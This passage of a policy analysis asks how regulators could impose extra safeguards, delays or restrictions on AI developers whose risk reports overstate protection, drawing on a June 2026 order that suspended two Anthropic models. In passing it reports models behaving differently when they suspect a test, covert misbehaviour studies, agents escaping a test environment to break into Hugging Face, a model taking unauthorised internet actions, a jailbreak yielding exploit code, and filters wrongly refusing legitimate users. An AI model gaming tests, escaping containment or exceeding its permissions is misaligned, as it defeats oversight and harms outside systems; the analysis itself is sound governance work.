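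Outside testers also get little time. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days, with only API access to the model. It called the evaluation preliminary and didn't try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator with legal powers could demand more time and better access, which would reduce the uncertainty. Such a regulator would also solve a problem of independence, since OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

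### Models that recognise tests

Tests of safe behaviour, which the robustness score depends on, can also be inaccurate because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in normal use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better because it knows it is being tested, or worse because it has worked out that a simulated action has no consequences.

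How much this matters is unclear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and looked for signs in their written reasoning that they suspected a test. In dangerous tasks, these signs appeared in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where the model kept controlling the robot. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with signs of suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without.

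If suspicion caused the difference between these rates, a tester would measure an unsafe rate of 36% for a model that suspected a fifth of its tests and 24% for one that suspected all of them, though both would be unsafe 39% of the time in ordinary use. However, the two groups of episodes may differ in other ways. For example, models may suspect a test more often when a request is blatantly dangerous, and they may refuse such requests more often whether or not they suspect a test. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test might call for a refusal, then that it probably called for completing the task, and carried out the task.

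Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence, but their results also vary. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced it. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), added or removed such reasoning in several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. The same paper studies models that recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a search of their written reasoning would miss that they had recognised it.

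A regulator therefore can't correct Model X's robustness score of 0.62 by a standard amount. The right correction may be close to zero for some models and large enough to move the score across the 0.75 minimum for others.

### Estimating losses in dollars

Another approach is to estimate the harm itself. A regulator could naturally express a shortfall as a figure such as "$200 million of extra damage a year", then compare it across developers and with the cost of repairs.

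*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that even the probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. Suppose each conversation with D's model has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a serious attack, and the model has a billion conversations a year. D could truthfully report that the risk per conversation is negligible, even though the chance of at least one serious attack in the year is about 63%. A regulator would have to specify the event before it could compare D's estimate with its own.

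The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first estimate these figures for a world without AI, then estimate how they change as AI models solve harder security tasks.

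In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 10%, the damage would rise to $300 million a year. The method is transparent, but errors multiply, so if each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

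Murray and colleagues asked 43 security experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to provide up to 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

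Because this takes weeks or months, the researchers also had a language model simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the human ones by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

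The language model's simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which a regulator might mistake for confidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The models' estimates centred on about 10%, while human experts showed no such agreement. Models trained on much the same text may simply repeat the same guess. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% for a very cheap one to 13.2% for an expensive one.

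Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same kind of multiplication to work out how much a developer must restrict access to a dangerous model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that restrictions would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of what open public access would cause to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year.

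That implies about $67 billion of extra damage a year under public access. Since the extra damage in Anterola and colleagues' model is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, the target would be about 7.5% at the low end of the interval and 0.75% at the high end. A developer ordered to meet the 1.5% target could reasonably ask why it shouldn't be 7.5%. The other inputs are just as open to dispute, because Anterola and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They acknowledge that the $1 billion limit comes from laws such as California's SB 53, where it refers to property damage in a single incident, not a yearly total. They found too little evidence to give any number for biological weapons.

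More work will narrow some of these ranges, especially for common crimes such as ransomware, where victims and insurers keep records. It will help less with the rare disasters that worry regulators most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that past data on such events are sparse or absent, and that the limits of expert estimates for frontier AI have not been studied enough.

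Dollar estimates are already useful for locating disagreements. If D and the regulator both estimated the four factors, they might agree about the damage per attack and the number of attackers, and disagree only about how often attackers get past the filters. They could then test how often that happens.

### Ranking is easier than measuring

A regulator could measure shortfalls by ranking them from least to most serious, or by putting a number on how much worse one is than another. A capital add-on of 1 percentage point is twice as large as one of 0.5, so an AI regulator that wanted to set its response in the same way would need to put a number on the shortfall.

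Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI tests can usually rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but isn't 50% better. The ranking holds even if the test is only loosely related to ability, but the size of the gap is meaningful only if the relation is almost exact. The same argument applies to Mehta's robustness score. A model at 0.62 is probably less stable than one at 0.75, but nothing shows that a shortfall of 0.13 is half as bad as one of 0.26.

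Even rankings may be only roughly accurate. The security organisation OWASP publishes an expert ranking of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combined this ranking with records of real incidents and could support only three tiers: two risks at the top, a tied group in the middle and a long tail. These tiers are about as precise as the three grades used here for D.

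Anterola and colleagues also rely on a ranking when they propose a trigger. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and they say this rule would stand even if their dollar figures changed. No model before 2026 finished the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

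Ten attempts are enough to show that both models can do it, but not how much better one is. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. This is meant to guard against a lucky result, but a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A regulator could instead require a lower end above 5%, which Mythos Preview would meet and GPT-5.5 would not. The computing budget also has to be fixed in advance, since models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

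The regulator could treat D's filters the same way. Suppose D's report claims that they stop 99% of attempts at misuse, but outside testers get through in ten of 100 independent attempts. The true failure rate is then probably between 5% and 18%. The regulator can confidently reject D's figure of 1%, but it can't tell whether the filters fail five times as often as D claimed or 18 times.

To grade the shortfall, the regulator has to consider the failure rate together with what the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards, and no accepted formula combines the two. A 10% failure rate is a minor shortfall if the model gives those people only what they could find in a textbook, but a 1% rate may be a serious one if it helps them shut down hospitals, because a determined attacker can try hundreds of times.

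Test results could therefore help a regulator defend the grade it chose for D, but deciding how strong the response to each grade should be would still require judgement.

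## Could stronger safeguards be the add-on?

Ordering a developer to strengthen its safeguards is the most direct response to a risk report that overstates them. A new safeguard adds protection as soon as it works, and a regulator can measure several aspects of its performance, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops. But the safeguard levels developers use today are too few and too vague to distinguish a slight weakness from a serious one. An order to fix a filter also requires the repair itself, whereas a bank holds a capital add-on while repairs are under way. A temporary measure, such as refusing a whole category of requests until the filter passes a test, is closer to an add-on.

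### The levels developers already use

Anthropic once sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It still keeps the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that screen requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) otherwise replaces the levels with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Three of the policy's thresholds show how the two sets differ.

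| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more kinds of use | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups, probably with security at about RAND's level 4 |
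| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log all critical development work and pursue ambitious security research | A similar argument that also covers teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders |

RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Because the developer didn't define the levels itself, a regulator could order it to move up one without first negotiating what that level requires. But there are only five levels, so each step is large.

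Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers held back, the least careful would set the pace. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons anyway, but makes no such promise for new ones. A regulator could therefore use the safeguards against new weapons that Anthropic recommends but hasn't committed to as the add-on. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the extra protection was unnecessary, though it could fairly object if its rivals didn't have to provide it too.

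OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a High model is released, and for a Critical model they must also do so during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the Critical rating in November, for a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

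These levels depend on what a model can do, so they don't change with the quality of its safeguards. Developer D's model would have the same level whether its filters stopped 90% of misuse or 99.9%. A regulator could order D to protect the model as if it had reached the next level, but OpenAI's scheme allows only one such increase, and none for a model already at Critical.

The standard at each level is vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards. A group of OpenAI's own safety leaders judges whether those safeguards suffice, and the company's top managers make the final decision. Zvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at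 any time.

Outsiders can grade these policies more finely than the companies do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. But these scores measure what a company has promised, and a regulator that doubts D's filters needs to know how well they work.

### Room for error

The EU's code of practice asks developers to leave a safety margin when they judge a risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, gives an example. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

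A capital buffer also protects against mistakes in a firm's estimate of its own risks. However, a bank's conservation buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and anyone can see how much of it is left after a bad year. OpenAI's margin is a rule for doubtful cases, so it has no size and nobody can see when it has run out. The developer also decides how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule, which is the judgement a regulator may distrust.

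A regulator can put a number on a margin if the margin applies to something testers can count. Suppose D and the regulator agree that the misuse filters may fail at most 5% of the time, and testers get through in three of 100 independent attempts. The measured rate, 3%, is low enough, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the regulator requires the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, D fails. D could pass with the same filters if testers made 1,000 attempts and still got through 3% of the time, because the interval would narrow to about 2% to 4.3%. The regulator could widen the margin by asking for a 99% interval. This would suit a minor shortfall, where D's evidence is thinner than its report claims.

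Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, included a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer". The buffer was meant to show that a model would stay below a dangerous threshold even if its developer scaled it up sixfold. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic instead asked whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Since February 2026 the policy has relied on strong arguments for safety.

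The number seems to have failed because it required forecasting what a larger model could do. Setting a margin on the failure rate of D's current filters requires only more testing, so it is less likely to fail in the same way.

### What a regulator could count

A filter's block rate, the share of harmful requests it blocks, is an incomplete measure of protection because attackers can try again. If a filter fails 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5%. Suspending the account after five attempts also lowers it to about 5%, even with the old filter, provided the attacker can't open another account. Under a requirement that covered only the block rate, D would get no credit for this cheaper fix.

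A filter also can't stop requests that never pass through it. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in the risk report that disclosed this. Contractors are presumably less likely than the public to misuse a model, but a regulator that checked only how well the filters worked when they were on would have missed the gap. If D's filters stop 99% of harmful requests in 95% of its traffic and cover none of the rest, they stop about 94% overall, and more than four-fifths of the failures occur in the unfiltered traffic.

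Developers can pay to extend their monitoring. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. If D spent $2 billion a year on computing and had to monitor half of it this way, the monitoring would cost about $200 million a year.

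The number of hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is the measure most like a price. It counts the time until testers succeed, unlike Mehta's testing hours, which count whether or not they do. At $300 an hour, a filter that takes 20 hours to defeat would cost an attacker $6,000, and one that takes 2,000 hours would cost $600,000. Few criminals would pay the higher sum to break into an ordinary company. But once one person finds a way through, others may be able to use it for free until D closes it.

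Automation could also make the figure out of date. Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with its recent bounties. If this self-assessment is right, a filter that resists people for 2,000 hours may resist a machine for far less time. But a regulator with a similar system could cheaply retest D's filters after every change.

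Response time is easy to measure, but the regulator should count it from the harmful act, not from the instruction to stop. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI says it can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That figure excludes the time it takes to notice the problem. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the company's earlier changes. If an alert does take 30 minutes, the 35 seconds are only about 2% of the delay.

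Some safeguards act before harm occurs. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that, after Anthropic's models reached outside systems during security tests, the company built a filter that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that gave it internet access. A regulator can learn from a result like this that a safeguard is needed, but not how strong it should be.

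Nobody knows how many points of block rate a minute of response time is worth, so a regulator couldn't demand "half a point more protection" and let D choose where to add it, as a bank can choose how to raise capital. The regulator could still set a separate requirement for each measure and have outsiders check the results. OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

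### Repair or add-on?

A bank can use its extra capital again once it has repaired its controls. But if a regulator orders D to build a better filter, the filter is itself the repair, and D should never remove it. Anthropic's response to its failed security tests included both a temporary restriction and a lasting repair. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, added the new filter, and kept the filter when testing resumed.

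A temporary safeguard would more closely resemble the add-on. It would be cruder than the proper safeguard, but D could put it in place within days and remove it once the proper one works. For example, D could refuse all requests to find or exploit security flaws until its misuse filters pass a test. If a tenth of the $10 billion that D expects from the new model comes from such work, the refusal would cost D about $2.7 million a day until the filters passed. That is more than the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond to a verifier.

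The repair would probably cost D much less than continuing to refuse security work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security after its incidents, according to CNA. If D did the same and each engineer cost $500,000 a year, it would pay $75 million a year, about as much as it would lose in four weeks of refusing security work. D's managers would have a strong reason to finish the repair quickly, which ANZ's managers may never have had.

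The regulator could also choose a less restrictive stopgap. It could let D keep helping customers find flaws in their own software but not exploit them, or require staff to review suspicious conversations without refusing any requests. OpenAI graded its own restrictions in a similar way after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company put its strictest safeguards on the riskiest work and paused other work until it met the new standard.

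### Developer D's filters

In the minor case, the regulator could let D release the model but give D 30 days to test the filters against newer tricks. Until the test results arrive, D's staff would have to review more of the suspicious conversations. The review would cost D a little money and hardly reduce its sales. If D missed the deadline, the regulator could require the model to refuse the riskiest requests.

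In the material case, outside testers got past the safeguards in ten of 100 attempts. The regulator could let D release the model on condition that it refuses all security work, and lift that condition once the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate was below 1%. D would need about 370 independent attempts with no successes, or more if some succeeded. The testers would also have to attack the temporary refusal, because it too depends on the model or a filter recognising what to refuse. If people could get past it easily, D should not release the model yet.

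The 30 days and the 1% would be judgements, like APRA's round sums. But D would know exactly what it had to achieve, and an outside tester could check whether it had.

Stronger safeguards don't solve the serious case, because neither D nor the regulator knows of any that would reliably work. D might propose several layers. If three filters each let through 10% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But filters built on similar methods tend to fail together, and if all three failed on the same attacks, 10% would still get through. Even one in 1,000 is too many when a single success could shut down hospitals and an attacker can try thousands of times. If the regulator ordered stronger safeguards, D would have to invent them, and the regulator would have to keep the model off the market until D did.

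### Dangers nobody has named

A bank's extra capital absorbs losses that nobody foresaw, but most misuse filters stop only what their designers anticipated. Developers know that they depend on foresight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The argument relies partly on the claim that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that the company has considered the important ways this could happen. The report lists as a limitation that some forms of misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such arguments may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

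Supporters of safeguards can reply that a safeguard can prevent harm, whereas capital only pays for it, which is plainly worse when people die. This reply is stronger for AI than for banking, because an AI developer's capital may never reach the victims.

Some safeguards also work even if nobody has identified the danger in advance. OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs works whatever the reason for the stop, and if it fails, it blocks every request. Cutting a model off from the internet during training limits what it can do to outsiders, whether it tries to steal data or does something nobody expected. A regulator that distrusts D's whole list of dangers, and not just its cyber filters, should therefore order more monitoring and containment before another filter.

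These general safeguards still have gaps that capital doesn't. A monitor has to detect a problem before anyone can stop it. If thieves copy the model's weights, D can't switch off the copy. Safeguards also don't compensate victims, so the objection holds for any harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

### What legitimate users lose

The cost of extra capital falls mainly on a bank's owners, though borrowers may pay some of it through higher interest rates. But stricter filters also turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said in September that it couldn't always tell weapons research from legitimate medical work, such as vaccine development, and that it blocked doubtful activity before it was certain. The Indian Express article *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company's rules for newer models cover a wider range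 of biology, including questions with harmless uses.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because most users are honest. Suppose D's customers make 10 million security requests a year, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. The present filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones. A stricter filter would stop 99% but wrongly refuse 5%. Each year, it would stop 400 more malicious requests and refuse about 400,000 more legitimate ones. That may be justified if each malicious request could lead to a serious attack, but not if most would have achieved nothing.

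Some of the people refused would have used the model to make others safer. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated as highly severe, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If D refused all security work for a year, defenders would lose this kind of help, while attackers could switch to another developer's model. D could exempt vetted customers, which would mean limiting who may use part of the model. For everyone else, the regulator should set a deadline for reviewing the stopgap and require D to report how many legitimate requests its filters refuse. The permanent filter should pass only if it rarely allows harmful requests and rarely refuses legitimate ones, since D could otherwise meet the security target by refusing almost everything.

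## Could a delayed or restricted release be the add-on?

A regulator can delay a model's release by ten days or ninety, or restrict it to 100 organisations. Delays and restrictions therefore have clear units, as a capital add-on does, but these units don't measure risk. A 30-day delay costs Developer D about $0.8 billion whether its filters are slightly weak or useless, and it makes the model safer only if somebody uses the month to repair or test something.

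The most complete real example is a US government order that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic fixed the alleged weakness in that time, but the government never published the evidence or criteria behind the order.

### Time and access

Time is the simpler scale. The regulator can forbid D from releasing its model before a certain date, or until D meets a condition such as passing an outside test.

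Restricting access gives the regulator more choices, because it can limit the number of users, what they may do with the model, or the countries where D may offer it. Developers already restrict access voluntarily. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

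A restricted release reduces the danger much more if it screens users than if it only limits their number. Cutting the number of users doesn't cut the danger in proportion. Suppose D's model would have 10 million users, including 1,000 criminals who each have a 1% chance of using it for a serious attack. At least one such attack is then almost certain. If the regulator admits a random tenth of the users, about 100 of them will be criminals, and the chance of an attack is still 63%. If it admits only customers whose identity and business D has checked, and five criminals pass the checks, the chance is about 5%.

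Disabling a function often costs a developer less than excluding users. Temporarily refusing all security work, as described in the previous section, would cost D about $2.7 million a day, a tenth of what it would lose by keeping the whole model off the market. Limits by country are easy to specify but hard to enforce online, and a developer may not know its users' nationality, as the June order showed.

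### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with filters to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

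On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

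Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

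### What the two sides disputed

The public learned the government's reasons mainly from David Sacks, previously the White House's AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

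Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It objected that a general standard of withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

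Anthropic later tested other models and reported that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Freifeld (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their request is better evidence because most of them had less to gain, but it doesn't show whether the same technique could have unlocked something worse than what Amazon found.

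The bypass may not have been the only reason. Semafor reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, a concern that a better filter would not address.

### A law about exports

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

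Both were hard to justify given the Commerce Department's earlier positions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Foreign users of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but never receive the model itself.

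Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the order covered every foreign national, though the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. A former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

Rozenshtein is less dismissive and finds the legal framework plausible on its face, especially for the model's weights and arguably for dangerous answers, such as those that would help someone build a cyberweapon. The department could also argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

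Even if a court upheld such an order, export law would be a poor basis for an add-on. It concerns who receives a technology and where they are, but D's misuse filter would be as weak against American criminals as against foreign ones.

### What Anthropic changed

By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

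Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

Anthropic also promised Lutnick that it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

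### What the 18 days cost

Anthropic lists the order among the business risks in its share prospectus and warns of "significant reputational harm" from similar actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus does not give the amount of revenue lost, so it can only be estimated roughly.

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day from all its products, which comes to $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in a tenth of this, Anthropic lost at most $230 million.

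The loss was probably smaller because customers could use older models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Customers who switched to Opus and used it just as much would still have paid half, which would reduce the loss to $115 million. That is still more than the annual cost to ANZ's shareholders of its A$1 billion add-on.

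The order lasted 18 days, more than a fifth of Fable 5's time as the newest version. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 84 days after Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so investors had to worry about the share offering as well as lost sales. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* describes how this added to the pressure to settle.

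*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (FutureSearch, 2026) suggests that the order mainly made bad outcomes more likely. The central forecast for yearly revenue stayed at $93 billion, while the low end of the range for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These are one outside forecaster's judgements, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

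Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to stronger rivals, disappointing models, seasonal effects and customers' dislike of Fable's data retention. He doesn't mention the government-ordered suspension. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. This safeguard may therefore have cost it more than the suspension did.

The suspension also hurt Anthropic's customers. They got no notice, and Spencer Fane points out that many contracts covered short outages and long ones but not an 18-day suspension by a government. Five senators wrote in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. The order may not have been the only cause, but customers who can't rely on an American model have a reason to try a Chinese one.

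### The order and the six tests

Lutnick's order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't identify them, so the restriction became total. The order had no working intermediate step for the first two weeks, until the annex of 26 June. A regulator that wants such steps from the start would have to require developers to build the tools for them before release, such as identity checks and switches to turn off single functions.

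Anyone could measure the length of the suspension. The extent of the partial release was harder to check, since it was unclear which companies the government would select. Fatimah (2026) reported this the next day in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

The order fails on proportionality because, without answers to lawmakers' questions, nobody could say whether 18 days was too long or too short. Four House members, including Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. They asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness first, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. In August the five senators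 were still asking how the government would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable danger.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to fill part of this gap. It would score each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the details. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. A regulator could assign each range of scores to a step on the access scale, though it shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies it regulates. Like other AI test scores, these scores would only rank bypasses.

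The order was certainly burdensome enough to prompt repair. Anthropic had a new filter within 18 days, whereas APRA saw no significant improvement at ANZ in five years. But such a burdensome measure can also push a company into repairs that do little good. Anthropic built the filter even though it maintained that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, and the filter hinders honest programmers.

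The order stopped misuse of both models through ordinary access, because from the first evening no customer could use either one. How much this protected anyone depends on the disputed facts. If rival models could do the same things, the order barely hindered attackers but still deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for two weeks.

The order was easy to reverse, and Sacks had said from the start that the government hoped to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to InfoQ (2026). But Anthropic didn't get the lost sales back, whereas a bank still owns its extra capital when an add-on ends.

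### Orders, requests and company choices

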